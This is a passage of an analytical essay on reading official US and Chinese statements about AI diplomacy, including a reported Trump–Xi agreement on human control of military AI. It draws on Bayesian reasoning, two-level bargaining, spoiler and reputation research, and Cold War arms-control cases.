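| Nobody in office | Scholars; retired officers; most *Global Times* commentary | Think tanks; former officials; company executives |

Trump's unscripted remarks are hard to weigh. He has more power than anyone who drafts a fact sheet, but fewer people check what he says. His December 2025 post allowing H200 sales soon became a regulation, but his remark in November about deciding on chip curbs came hours after his government had announced them. Such remarks are decent evidence of what he wants that day, but a Chinese analyst should wait for a text that officials must carry out before treating one as policy.

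Xi's published words go through much more editing, which makes them a better guide to the official line. The editing also means that outsiders almost never hear him hesitate or change his mind.

### What the speaker would lose

A costly signal is an action or promise that an actor with other intentions would find too expensive to imitate. In *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner apply the idea to AI. They distinguish four ways of making a signal costly:

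- **Tying hands.** A leader makes a public promise that voters or allies would punish him for breaking.
- **Sunk costs.** A government spends money that it cannot get back, for instance on a centre for testing military AI.
- **Instalment costs.** It commits itself to go on paying, perhaps by accepting regular inspections.
- **Reducible costs.** It pays at the start but can recover the cost later if it behaves as promised. A company that holds back a model for more tests loses sales now, and may win them back from customers who trust it more.

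A government body gives up very little when it makes a promise that another body would have to carry out. China's foreign ministry or the US Treasury could call for human control of weapons without giving up any weapons or slowing its own operations. The two countries' armed forces would have to accept slower weapons systems, because a person would need to check each target.

Some invented percentages show the difference. Suppose a foreign ministry would endorse human control 90% of the time if its government meant to keep the promise, and 80% of the time if it did not. The likelihood ratio is 0.90/0.80, or about 1.1, so the endorsement is very weak evidence that the government means to keep the promise. An army that would have to redesign its weapons might make the promise 60% of the time if it meant to comply and 20% if it did not. The likelihood ratio is then 3, so the army's promise is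 stronger evidence.

Official statements that are easy to make can still have some effect at home. An officer who distrusts autonomous weapons can quote Xi's phrase, or an American president's, when arguing against a colleague who wants to buy them.

### Counting echoes

Suppose an analyst starts with even odds that China would accept a binding limit on autonomous weapons. All the ratios here are invented. Xi then makes a statement that is twice as likely if China would accept a limit as if it would not. The odds rise to 2 to 1, a probability of about 67%.

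Three ministries repeat what he said. If the analyst treats each as a separate source with a ratio of 2, the odds become

2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 to 1,

or 94%. But ministries repeat what the leader says whether or not he means it. If that is all they are doing, each repetition has a ratio of 1 and the figure stays at 67%.

A military journal then publishes an article against any limit. Suppose such an article is 1.5 times as likely if China would refuse a limit as if it would accept one. The odds that China would accept then fall from 2:1 to 2/1.5, or about 1.33:1, which is a probability of 57%.

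A ministry's repetition of the leader's line often falls between an echo and independent support. A ministry that disliked the line might delay repeating it or leave out a phrase, so prompt repetition is some evidence. If each ministry's prompt repetition had a likelihood ratio of 1.1, the three together would raise the 67% to about 73%, still far short of 94%.

Set phrases make it easier to trace when one official statement echoes another. On 25 September Xi and Trump agreed to build a relationship of strategic stability "based on respect, fairness and reciprocity", according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on constructive strategic stability* (2026). Xi used those three nouns again when he met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November. A week later a journalist asked the defence ministry whether China would welcome a visit from the American defence secretary. China's Ministry of National Defense's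 *Transcript of the November 2026 Press Conference* (2026) records that the spokesman, Chen Xi, neither accepted nor refused, and used the same three nouns. His answer shows that the ministry knew the leader's line, but it hardly shows that Chinese officers had reached the same view on their own.

Timing can help to identify whether one statement repeats another, but it isn't decisive. Jiang Bin's press conference on 24 September began at 3 p.m. in Beijing (3 a.m. in Washington), according to the ministry's September transcript, so he spoke hours before Xi made his remarks on AI at the White House. The two statements still weren't independent, because both men were drawing on a line that was several years old.

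The statement by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, is harder to weigh. In mid-September he called for China to quickly set up a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). He spoke before Xi gave his speech in Washington, so he could not have been echoing it. But Party leaders had been asking for something similar since July 2024, and a security minister has his own reasons to warn about risks. His statement warrants a ratio a little above 1, mainly because he asked for speed.

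### The Washington summit in September

Before Xi's visit, Trump posted that the two men would discuss "Super Intelligence" but that he would like to leave it where it was. At the White House on 24 September, Xi said that the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI development "always under human control". The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) interpreted the post as a sign that Trump would maintain his long-standing opposition to guardrails, and Xi's remark as a sign of some openness to setting boundaries.

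That contrast describes the tone fairly, but it is weaker evidence of intentions because neither man mentioned a particular rule. Xi could sincerely want people to control AI and still refuse a limit on the size of Chinese models, and Trump could leave American rules alone and still agree to talk. Xi's remark was prepared, addressed to a foreign audience and based on an old phrase, so he would probably have made it whether or not he was ready to accept a limit. Trump's post is somewhat stronger evidence about American policy, because he said what he did not want to do and can refuse to sign a new curb.

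Each government then published its own account. China issued a readout, which is a government's official summary of a meeting, and the White House published a fact sheet that served the same purpose, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The News International's *Was AI the real breakthrough at Xi-Trump summit?* (2026) compares the two accounts. The Americans announced a formal "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another session due by November. According to the Chinese readout, Xi told Trump that they could keep exchanging views on AI's benefits and risks and work to prevent its misuse. China's commerce ministry confirmed that its senior trade negotiators had held their first talks on AI with the Americans that week.

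The two accounts therefore agree that the talks would continue. This is the summit's firmest result on AI, because each government published it and could embarrass the other by denying it. Both governments also announced a channel for handling AI incidents. None of this contradicts Trump's post, since a dialogue does not add any restrictions.

On one small point, the American account claimed more than later Chinese texts support. The White House said that the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Eight weeks later, Xinhua's English readout of the Shenzhen meeting still used "artificial intelligence". Xi may have agreed only that Americans could use the new term, or the White House may have reported a polite response as an agreement. Either possibility is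 a reason for caution when an American official is the only source for something Xi has accepted.

### The reported agreement in Shenzhen

On 20 November, the day after the leaders met in Shenzhen, Bessent told the American business channel CNBC that they had agreed on the military use of AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes three versions of the agreement from that interview:

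- People should always take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes.
- AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions".
- No "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved.

The three versions would forbid different things. A drone that picked out and destroyed a single truck on its own would violate the first version but might be acceptable under the other two, which cover only major actions. All three depend on what "involved" means. An officer who approves a list of 500 targets in the morning has been involved in every strike that day, even if software chose the targets and he read none of the files.

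China's account includes no such agreement. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should communicate and coordinate to guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it always remains under human control. The readout does not mention weapons or armed forces in connection with AI. It reports that "the two sides agreed" to draw up an action plan for their relationship, but it does not present the AI sentence as something they agreed. Chinese officials draft such texts carefully, so the difference is probably deliberate.

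Translation doesn't explain the gap, because the French version, Xinhua's *Xi Jinping rencontre Donald Trump* (2026), and Xinhua's Russian version both have the same line about human control. The versions do differ slightly elsewhere. On Taiwan, the English text has Xi asking the United States to "do the right thing", while the French has him asking it to continue acting properly, which implies that it already does. Anyone basing an argument on the Taiwan sentence would need the Chinese original.

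The many copies of the readout do not add support either. China Military, the army's English-language website, carried it the same evening but credited Xinhua, so this does not show that the army endorses Xi's line on AI. The leaders of China, Russia and the United States also issued a declaration that day, in which they promised talks on reducing nuclear risks but did not mention AI (Xinhua, *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace*, 2026). That omission is weak evidence against Bessent, because Russia would have had to accept any sentence on AI.

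China's defence ministry could have mentioned the agreement on 26 November, when a journalist asked about an American visit and referred to the Shenzhen meeting. Chen Xi said that China would work with the United States to carry out the leaders' "important consensus", but did not mention AI. Xinhua left the exchange out of its summary of the press conference, which is one reason to read the transcript. The phrase "important consensus" could cover a private promise about military AI, but Chinese spokesmen use it after most summits.

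Beijing has therefore not confirmed the agreement in any of these statements. Its silence matters because China has confirmed something similar before. After Xi met President Biden in Lima in November 2024, both governments stated that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

Suppose Bessent's report alone would make it 3 to 1 that Xi had accepted a specific limit on military AI. Suppose too that the Chinese readout would mention such a limit 70% of the time if he had accepted one, and would mention it 5% of the time if he had not. The silence has a likelihood ratio of

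0.30/0.95, or about 0.32.

The odds fall from 3 to about 0.95, a probability of 49%. These percentages are also invented. Someone who thinks China would usually keep a military promise private would use a figure well below 70%, and the silence would then lower the odds less.

There are good reasons to believe a looser version of Bessent's account. He leads the American side of the AI talks and had just returned from Shenzhen. Chinese officials have endorsed human control of weapons for years, and Pentagon policy requires human judgement over the use of force. Xi could easily have repeated China's position and Trump agreed with it, and Bessent could then have described the exchange as an agreement. An agreement of that kind would not require either military to change anything.

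Neither of the bodies running the talks controls the weapons. Bessent runs the Treasury, and trade negotiators from the commerce ministry have represented China. The Pentagon and the Central Military Commission would have to turn a promise into orders. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted on 28 November that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

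### Division, audience or ambiguity

Statements that seem to conflict may be compatible, as Trump's post and the announcement of a dialogue were. When they do conflict, three explanations are common, and each leads to a different forecast.

Officials may actually disagree. If so, they would probably contradict one another in front of the same audience, and their departments would probably act inconsistently. If Bessent wanted a limit on military AI and the Pentagon did not, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth might narrow the promise in public, or his department might keep buying weapons that the promise would forbid. A change of personnel could then change the policy. Bessent said in the same interview that administration officials were all committed to following Trump's instructions. He would have said so whether or not they agreed about AI, so his statement is not evidence against a split.

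A government may also send different messages to different audiences. Bessent was speaking to American viewers two weeks after his party lost the midterm elections, and he listed the agreement among the major achievements of the trip. He also told them that American laboratories had to stay ahead of "dangerous" Chinese models. Xinhua's account, for Chinese and foreign readers, presented Xi as the statesman who had raised the dangers of AI. If the difference in audience explains the conflict, each government will probably keep telling its own version without correcting the other's, and its departments will probably follow a single policy. A joint text would probably include only what both audiences could accept.

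The third possibility is that the negotiators left the matter vague on purpose. Both sides can easily agree on "human control" as long as nobody defines it. Once they have to decide whether an officer must approve each target, each side may find that it has already bought something the definition would forbid. If the ambiguity is deliberate, officials in both countries should use the same few words and decline to explain them. Chinese spokesmen do decline to elaborate, but so routinely that it is only weak evidence of a deliberate plan. At a Chinese foreign ministry press conference on 20 November 2026, a journalist asked how China would respond if Washington hosted another three-way summit, and spokesman Guo Jiakun referred him to the readout. At another on 23 November, a journalist asked whether the three leaders had discussed Ukraine, and Guo answered that China had already released information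 on the summit.

These explanations can be true together. Divided officials may use vague words because they cannot agree on precise ones. Bessent may also have spoken loosely on television, in which case other American officials will probably stop repeating the claim or weaken it.

Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the Group of 20 summit in Miami in mid-December. If both governments publish a sentence there on people and military AI, it will be much more likely that the leaders agreed on something in Shenzhen. If that sentence leaves "major" and "involved" undefined, the ambiguity could still be deliberate. Matching instructions to the two armed forces would be far stronger evidence of an agreement, because officers would have to obey them. If neither government's account of the summit mentions the subject, the case for a real agreement will be weaker than it was in November.

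### Choosing the convenient statement

People tend to treat the statement that fits their existing view as sincere and explain the others away. In the invented example about autonomous weapons, a reader who distrusts China dismisses Xi's statement and its three repetitions as propaganda, keeps the article in the military journal, and arrives at 40%. A reader who hopes for an agreement counts Xi and each ministry separately, ignores the article, and arrives at 94%. Weighing the same five statements consistently gives 57%.

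Analysts can check their judgment by imagining the same kind of source taking the opposite position. An American who dismisses Xi's call for human control because it required nothing of him should be equally cautious about Bessent's announcement, which required nothing of the Treasury. A Chinese analyst who quotes Trump's post as proof that Washington rejects all limits should ask whether he would have given a friendlier post the same weight. Consistency is easier if analysts decide how much weight to give each type of source before reading the statement.

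How the analyst found a statement also affects its weight. The ratio of 1 to 1.5 for the military article applies if he came across it in a journal he reads regularly. If he searched thousands of articles for one like it, the ratio should be close to 1, for the same reason that warnings found after the 2007 anti-satellite test proved little. The same is true of a Chinese researcher who searches the speeches of 535 members of Congress for a threat.

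## Whether internal divisions make agreements fragile

If Trump and Xi did agree in Shenzhen to keep people involved in military decisions about AI, each would still depend on officers, officials and companies at home to carry out the agreement. Internal opponents can block an agreement before the leaders sign it or sabotage it afterwards, and a later government can abandon it. A remedy for one of these threats can make another worse. For example, requiring a legislature's consent may make an agreement harder to undo, but it makes the agreement harder to reach.

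### Bargaining at two tables

Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, describes a two-level game in which a national leader sits at two tables, one with foreign leaders and the other with legislators, government agencies, interest groups and the leader's own advisers. A move that makes sense at one table may be ruinous at the other. A government's win-set is all the agreements it could get accepted at home, and two governments can only make a deal that falls inside both win-sets.

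Putnam's model counts any decision that an agreement needs to take effect as acceptance at home, even if there is no vote. One example is a trade union's decision to cooperate with an austerity programme. Japan's armed forces had a special say over the London Naval Treaty of 1930. The model therefore fits China too, where an agreement on military AI would fail if the army ignored it.

Suppose limits on AI training are scored for strictness from 0 (no limit) to 100 (a complete halt). One government could get anything from 20 to 60 accepted at home. Below 20 its safety officials would call the deal worthless, and above 60 its companies would revolt. The other government could accept anything from 50 to 90, so a deal between 50 and 60 is possible. But if the first government has a veto player, such as a general whose consent the leader needs, who accepts nothing above 45, its win-set (the range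 of deals it can get accepted at home) shrinks to 20 to 45. No deal is then possible, even if everyone else in both governments would accept 55.

The other side may be able to win the general's consent with a concession. Putnam argues that a concession's value depends much more on whom it wins over than on its total benefit to the country. Cheaper medical imports would not sway the general, but an exemption for missile defence might raise his ceiling from 45 to 52 and reopen a narrow range. President Carter offered wavering senators public works projects, among other favours, to get the Panama Canal Treaty approved.

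Division can also widen a win-set. Suppose 45% of a legislature prefers limit A to no deal, and no deal to limit B. Another 45% prefers B to no deal, and no deal to A. The remaining 10% prefers B to A, and A to no deal. Either limit would then beat no deal by 55% to 45%. If instead 90% held the first view and 10% the last, only A could pass. Putnam uses this example to show that a divided government may reach a deal more easily than one committed to a single policy.

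Robert Putnam's main example is the Bonn economic summit of 1978. West Germany promised a fiscal stimulus worth 1% of its national output, Japan promised to aim for 7% growth, and the United States promised to lift its controls on oil prices. In each government, a powerful minority already wanted what the other countries were demanding and used the foreign pressure to win the argument at home. The governments carried out nearly all of the package.

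An AI agreement could work this way if Chinese officials who wanted stricter testing could cite a promise to Washington when arguing with colleagues. But in many arms talks, each country's factions disagree only about how hard to push the other side. Neither negotiator then has allies among the other country's factions, and hard-line opposition makes the talks more likely to fail. Putnam also suggests that foreign pressure is more likely to backfire when it comes from a country the public sees as an adversary.

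Milne (2011), in *The 1968 Paris peace negotiations*, uses archives on the Vietnam talks to challenge Putnam's two-table model, which leaves out direct dealings between foreigners and Americans outside the government. Notes by an aide to Richard Nixon, then running for president, record talk of a "monkey wrench" in the peace effort, and Nixon's campaign encouraged South Vietnam's leaders to stay away from the talks. It is hard to tell how much difference this made, since those leaders had their own reasons for refusing. Putnam admits that ignoring such contacts is a considerable simplification.

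### What a tied negotiator gains

Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a negotiator who visibly cannot make concessions may get better terms. Suppose the general's ceiling is 52 instead of 45. The two governments might have settled on 55 without him, halfway between 50 and 60, but now they cannot go above 52, which suits the first side if it wanted a loose limit. American negotiators used this argument with Panama, warning that any canal treaty had to be acceptable to 67 senators.

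But if the general's ceiling is 49, the tied negotiator gets no deal. Schelling himself warned that such tactics could end in stalemate. The other side also has to believe that the general really limits what the negotiator can accept. Pleading domestic trouble is so common that a British diplomat quoted by Putnam called it "the natural thing to say at the beginning of a tough negotiation". And if a negotiator persuades the other side that his government is hard to move, they have reason to doubt that he can deliver and may demand more in return for the risk.

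Carter dealt with this problem before the Bonn summit. He wanted the Germans to believe that he could not free oil prices immediately but could do so by 1981, so he sent Senator Robert Byrd to Bonn and explained his political difficulties at length to the German chancellor.

Xi would find it harder than Trump to plead domestic opposition, because foreigners think he can overrule anyone. Putnam makes the same point about entrenched dictatorships. Chinese negotiators therefore have a reason to let foreigners hear about hawks in the army, just as American negotiators have a reason to exaggerate the Senate's hostility. A claim of internal division made during a negotiation is weak evidence. Governments are also bad at checking such claims. According to Putnam, the negotiators at Bonn were usually wrong about politics in one another's countries.

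### Promises that leaders cannot deliver

Putnam calls it involuntary defection when a government breaks a promise because it cannot get the promise accepted at home. For example, Japan's prime minister, Eisaku Sato, made President Nixon a promise about textiles that he could not keep. In 1979 Carter signed SALT II, a treaty with the Soviet Union that limited long-range nuclear weapons. Many senators already opposed it, and after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan that December, Carter asked the Senate to put it aside. The Senate never voted on it, but both countries broadly observed its limits until 1986. A treaty that fails at home may therefore still restrain both sides for some years.

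When internal divisions keep a government from honoring a promise, its foreign partner may be unable to tell this from cheating, since a government that cheats can always blame its legislature. If Trump had promised an ally the chip curbs that the Commerce Department left unpublished for months in 2026, the ally might reasonably have suspected either internal divisions or cheating.

A leader can also block an agreement that the public and legislature would accept. Putnam estimates that about 80% of the American public and Senate would have accepted the Versailles Treaty in 1919 with certain reservations, which Britain and France could have tolerated. President Woodrow Wilson refused to compromise, telling the French ambassador, "I shall consent to nothing." An observer who assumed that leaders always want the deals they negotiate would have blamed only the Senate.

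### Sabotage after the signing

A spoiler is a group that cannot block an agreement but can wreck it afterwards. Kydd and Walter (2002), in *Sabotaging the Peace*, model how a small group can use violence to do this. In their model, moderates on two sides are trying to make peace, but neither side is sure that the other will keep it. Extremists on one side then attack the other. The attack works if it makes the side that was attacked doubt the other side's moderates' will or ability to restrain their own people. The victims cannot easily see how hard those moderates tried to prevent the attack, so they judge mainly by the fact that it happened.

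The model has a surprising implication, which is that extremists are most likely to succeed when the other side thinks the moderates are strong. Some invented numbers show why. Suppose the other side is 70% confident that the moderates are sincere. Strong moderates who were sincere would let an attack through 20% of the time, while insincere ones would let it through 90% of the time. After an attack, confidence in their sincerity falls to

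(0.70 × 0.20) / (0.70 × 0.20 + 0.30 × 0.90) = 0.14/0.41,

or about 34%. Weak moderates might let an attack through 90% of the time if they were sincere and 95% if they were not. Confidence in them would then hardly move, falling from 70% to 69%. They may be unable to keep order, but the other side knew that when it signed.

Kydd and Walter also report figures for fourteen peace agreements that ended civil wars between 1988 and 1998. The parties carried out 60% of the agreements reached without terrorist violence during the talks, and 25% of the others. With fourteen cases, these percentages must be six out of ten and one out of four, so one more success in the smaller group would have doubled its rate.

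Kydd and Walter's main case is the Israeli-Palestinian peace process of the 1990s. Their paper *The Strategies of Terrorism* describes how attacks by the Islamist group Hamas coincided with the approval and implementation of accords. Hamas also attacked more before the Israeli elections of 1996 and 2001, when the more conciliatory Labor Party was in office. The Palestinian leader, Yasser Arafat, had won an election in early 1996 and looked strong, so many Israelis concluded that he could stop the attacks but did not want to. Labor lost both elections, which fits Kydd and Walter's model, although Israelis had other reasons to vote against Labor.

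Later research supports part of this account. Joseph Young and Michael Findley found that terrorism by fringe groups can derail peace processes during civil wars, and that attacks after a lull often lead to renewed war, according to American University (2016). Reiter (2016) built a global dataset of spoiling and concluded that it threatens peace only under specific conditions, and that it often exposes flaws in the agreement itself. Some agreements that spoilers seemed to destroy may therefore have been failing already.

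A spoiler could undermine an AI agreement without violence. A Chinese army unit could launch an unauthorised cyber operation, or an American engineer could leak the weights of a restricted model. Such acts are more dangerous because, as Jervis found, governments look more united from abroad than they are. An American who believes that Xi controls everything will take the army unit's operation as Xi's own decision, just as Israelis blamed Arafat for attacks by Hamas. Assuming that China is a single actor would therefore help the people trying to wreck the agreement.

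Kydd and Walter recommend that outsiders monitor both sides, so that each can see whether the other is making an effort. For AI, the governments could agree in advance which records to hand over after a suspicious incident and how soon. An honest government could then show that it had tried to prevent the incident, and a refusal to hand over the records would be informative.

### When somebody else takes over

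Brett Ashley Leeds, Michaela Mattes and Jeremy Vogel studied broken military alliances from 1919 to 1989 in *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments* (2009). They distinguished a change of leader alone from a change in the groups whose support the leader depends on. Non-democracies were more likely to break an alliance when a new leader relied on different groups from his predecessor. This kind of change made much less difference in democracies, which suggests that democratic institutions make it harder for new leaders to abandon their predecessors' commitments.

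On this evidence, an agreement with Xi would be more likely to last if his successor relied on the same parts of the Communist Party for support. The finding about democracies gives Chinese negotiators only limited reassurance, because the study covered formal alliances and an agreement to limit AI may be only a political promise. President Obama, for example, never submitted the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran to the Senate as a treaty, and President Trump abandoned it in 2018.

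A new leader may hesitate to break a predecessor's promise if doing so would hurt the country's reputation. In *Leader Influence and Reputation Formation in World Politics*, Renshon, Dafoe and Huth tested whether reputation attaches to the country or to the leader. They ran two survey experiments, one about an abstract conflict between countries A and B and the other about a detailed conflict between the United States and Iran, based on a war game. Respondents learned whether a country had stood firm or backed down in an earlier crisis, and whether its current leader had been in charge then. They then judged how likely the country was to stand firm now. The experiments also varied how much influence the leader had.

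The measure of reputation was

*θ* = P(stands firm now | stood firm before) − P(stands firm now | backed down before).

A country has a reputation of its own if its past firmness raises expectations of firmness even when a different leader was in charge at the time. Any additional increase when the leader is the same reflects the leader's reputation. Both kinds of reputation appeared in both experiments, and the leader's was about half the size of the country's. For example, if firmness under an earlier leader raised expectations of firmness by 20 percentage points, firmness under the current leader would raise them by about 30. The leader's share was larger when the leader had more influence over policy.

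These results concern a reputation for standing firm in a crisis, and a reputation for keeping promises may work differently. Renshon and colleagues surveyed members of the public, though they expect the effects to be larger among world leaders. If leaders judge promises the same way, the next president would inherit much of the damage from a broken American promise on AI. Because Xi dominates Chinese policy, a promise he kept would be better evidence about him than about his successor.

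Researchers have often skipped the question. In a sample of 42 prominent works on reputation, Renshon and colleagues found that 69% treated reputation as belonging to the country and 21% treated it as belonging to the leader.

Even leaders with a perfect record cannot guarantee what their successors will want. Patell and Guest call this the "type shift" problem, where a government's type is how strongly it would want to use overwhelming power from AI against its rivals. A promise is evidence only of a government's current type, no matter how much the government sacrifices to make it. New people may take office before the government has that power, or the same people may become more aggressive as it comes within reach.

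The problem makes preventive war more likely in Patell and Guest's model. Even a rival that fully believes the government's current promise has to allow for the chance that the government turns aggressive before it gains overwhelming power. Suppose again that the rival would attack if it put the risk of subjugation above 10%. If the government had a 3% chance of turning aggressive each year (an invented figure), the cumulative chance would pass 10% in the fourth year, at 1 − 0.97⁴, or about 11.5%. A sincere president with two years left in office therefore cannot offer much reassurance about a technology that may arrive in five years.

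Patell and Guest propose remedies that would make a change of policy slower or more visible. The United States could adopt public procedures for changing the rules that its government's AI models follow, tell more members of Congress about secret weapons programmes, and require the president to consult Congress before a first strike. Present law lets a president limit notice of some covert operations to eight congressional leaders. None of the bills to reform war powers that they cite became law. Regular talks are easier to arrange and would give a rival repeated evidence about whether American aims had changed. Promises from Beijing are also vulnerable to unseen changes of policy, because the leadership can rewrite internal rules without telling outsiders.

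### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned the development, production and stockpiling of germ weapons but did not provide for routine inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then greatly expanded its secret programme. Alongside the defence ministry's laboratories, it created Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that posed as a civilian drug and vaccine business. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat.

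The top Soviet leadership knew about the biological weapons programme, so the common description of it as one part of a state breaking a treaty without the rest knowing is only half right. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), a history by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, reports that the Party and government leadership under Leonid Brezhnev authorised the expansion. The defence ministry's Fifteenth Directorate, the heads of Biopreparat and parts of the KGB also knew. Many of the scientists and workers saw only their own part of the work, and some believed it was for defence.

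Most Soviet diplomats probably did not know the details of their country's biological weapons programme. Victor Israelyan, who worked on the Biological Weapons Convention for the foreign ministry, later recalled that the military had not minded signing it because, without international inspections, nobody would find out. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected in 1989 and gave Britain its first detailed inside account of the programme.

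Mikhail Gorbachev's knowledge of the programme is better documented than Brezhnev's. David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009) draws on the papers of a Central Committee official, which include an account of the programme sent to Gorbachev in May 1990. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, claimed that Gorbachev had approved a plan for it several years earlier. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

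Leaders approved the violation, so the army was not acting on its own. But the programme was secret, and many of the people who had to defend the treaty abroad did not know about it. A Soviet diplomat could sincerely deny that it existed, so his sincerity was not reliable evidence of what the government was doing.

A much smaller American case comes closer to disobedience. Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969 and extended the ban to toxins in 1970. A CIA scientist nevertheless kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin in a laboratory, which the agency's director disclosed to a Senate committee in 1975. One official could hide that amount without the money and protection from the top that a programme with its own factories needed.

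AI has equivalents of both cases. Training a frontier model takes a large data centre, so a faction would struggle to do it for long without its own leaders noticing. A copy of a finished model takes up very little space, so an intelligence officer who kept one after being ordered to delete it would be much harder to catch.

### When division makes a promise firmer

Divided governments may also make more reliable partners. George Tsebelis argued in *Veto Players* (2002) that policy changes less when more bodies have to consent and when their aims are further apart. The bodies that make an agreement hard to reach could therefore also make it hard to abandon. Suppose three bodies each have a 20% chance of wanting to leave an agreement during the next four years, and decide independently. If all three must consent to leaving, the chance of leaving is 0.20³, or less than 1%. If any of them can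 end the agreement alone, the chance is about 49%.

In the United States, two-thirds of the senators voting must approve a treaty, but presidents have withdrawn from treaties without asking the Senate. Trump did so in 2019 with the INF treaty, which had banned a whole class of American and Russian missiles. A president would find it harder to escape a limit that Congress had also written into law, because only Congress could repeal it, but he could still enforce it weakly. China's leadership can reverse itself quickly, though ministries that had gained budgets and posts from an agreement would have reasons to defend it.

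Division may also help when a well-known hawk signs the agreement. Voters cannot easily judge whether a rival will keep its word. They may suspect that a dove would have signed anything, but take a hawk's signature as a sign that the deal is safe. In *The Politics of Risking Peace* (2005), Kenneth Schultz models the domestic risks of offering cooperation to a rival, and hawks have this kind of advantage at home in his model. Michaela Mattes and Jessica Weeks tested the idea with survey experiments in *Hawks, Doves, and Peace* (2019). Respondents were more confident in reconciliation when a hawkish leader pursued it, and the hawk kept this advantage whether the effort succeeded or failed.

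Nixon's 1972 visit to China is the usual example of a hawk winning domestic support for diplomacy with an adversary more easily than a dove could. Ronald Reagan's INF treaty is another. The Senate approved it by 93 votes to 5 in 1988, after Carter had failed to get SALT II ratified. But comparing the two treaties overstates the advantage of being a hawk, because Reagan was dealing with Gorbachev, while Carter had to contend with the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

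Support from Tom Cotton or John Moolenaar, both strong critics of Beijing, would protect an AI agreement from Republican attack better than support from a safety institute. Support from a Chinese general known for distrusting Washington might also protect it inside the People's Liberation Army, although the experiments measured public opinion and provide little evidence about generals. A hawk's support also helps mainly at home, since Beijing might suspect that Cotton had supported a limit only because it hurt China more than the United States.

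### Who would have to keep an AI limit

Suppose Washington and Beijing agreed that developers must notify both governments and pass agreed safety tests before any training run above a certain size. The table lists the bodies on which the agreement would probably depend.

| Task | United States | China | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the limit | President; the Senate for a treaty; both houses for a law | Xi and the Politburo Standing Committee; the legislature's standing committee for a treaty | A veto or a long delay |
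| Turn it into rules | Commerce Department, with new powers from Congress | NDRC; Cyberspace Administration; industry and science ministries | Late or vague rules |
| Find large data centres | Commerce and Energy departments | NDRC; industry ministry; provincial governments | Officials overlook a site or protect it |
| Obey it in civilian work | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other firms | Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and other firms; state laboratories | A firm disguises a run or moves it abroad |
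| Obey it in secret work | Armed forces; National Security Agency; CIA | People's Liberation Army; Ministry of State Security | A hidden project, with or without the leader's approval |
| Punish violations | Commerce and Justice departments; courts | Ministries; Party discipline bodies; Central Military Commission | Officials excuse a valuable firm or agency |

If an agreed limit needed six bodies in each country to cooperate, and each had a 95% chance of doing so, the chance that all twelve would is 0.95¹², or about 54%. This calculation assumes that the bodies act independently and that any single failure would end the agreement. But a late rule from the Commerce Department would do less harm than a secret army project, and the two governments could agree beforehand which failures to correct and which would end the deal.

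Of the three threats, a veto is probably the least serious for a loose political promise, because Trump and Xi can make such a promise on their own authority. A new government can drop it just as easily. Trump leaves office in January 2029, so a limit meant to last into the 2030s would need an American law, and the Congress that takes office in January 2027 probably could not pass one without support from both parties. Passing a law would take longer, but it would also show Beijing that the promise did not depend on Trump alone.

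Division among civilian bodies looks manageable. Only a few companies in each country can train frontier models, and they depend on chips and electricity that governments can track. Rival companies would also have a reason to report one another. Military and intelligence work is a bigger problem, since the Soviet case involved people whom diplomats could not question and foreigners could not inspect. Neither country is likely to open its secret data centres to the other. An AI limit would either exempt these centres, which would leave out some of the most dangerous uses, or cover them without inspections, leaving each side to suspect the other of cheating.

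## Whether internal divisions open more channels

Divisions that make an agreement harder to enforce may also give outsiders more people to talk to. If some officials, officers or scientists in a rival country want restraint, foreigners can tell them things their colleagues hide from them, give them arguments, and make offers that help them at home. If the country were a single actor, talking to anyone except its leader would achieve little. The best evidence that such contacts can matter comes from the Cold War.

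### Soviet and Western scientists

In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista traces how private contacts between Soviet and Western scientists influenced Soviet arms policy. The scientists met at the Pugwash conferences from 1957. In the 1960s American participants argued that missile defences would only make each side build more missiles. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, rejected that argument when Robert McNamara put it to him in 1967. But in 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting such defences, and Evangelista gives the scientists part of the credit.

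In a stronger case from 1986, Yevgeny Velikhov, a physicist who advised Mikhail Gorbachev, agreed with the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, that American seismologists could put instruments near the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. Gorbachev had halted Soviet nuclear tests the year before, and American officials had objected that a test ban would be too hard to verify. The seismologists were at work near the site by July, and they could hardly have stayed without the leadership's consent. Their presence was therefore much better evidence that Velikhov had reached a decision-maker than anything he said at a conference.

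Evangelista attributes the pattern to how each state was organised. A centralised state gives foreigners few ways to reach policymakers, but if the leader accepts an idea, the officials below have to carry it out. Access is easy in the United States, but persuading one official or one house of Congress does little to decide policy. In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to stop all but the smallest American tests for a year. Negotiators dropped the measure in October, and American testing went on. The Soviet Union resumed its own tests in February 1987.

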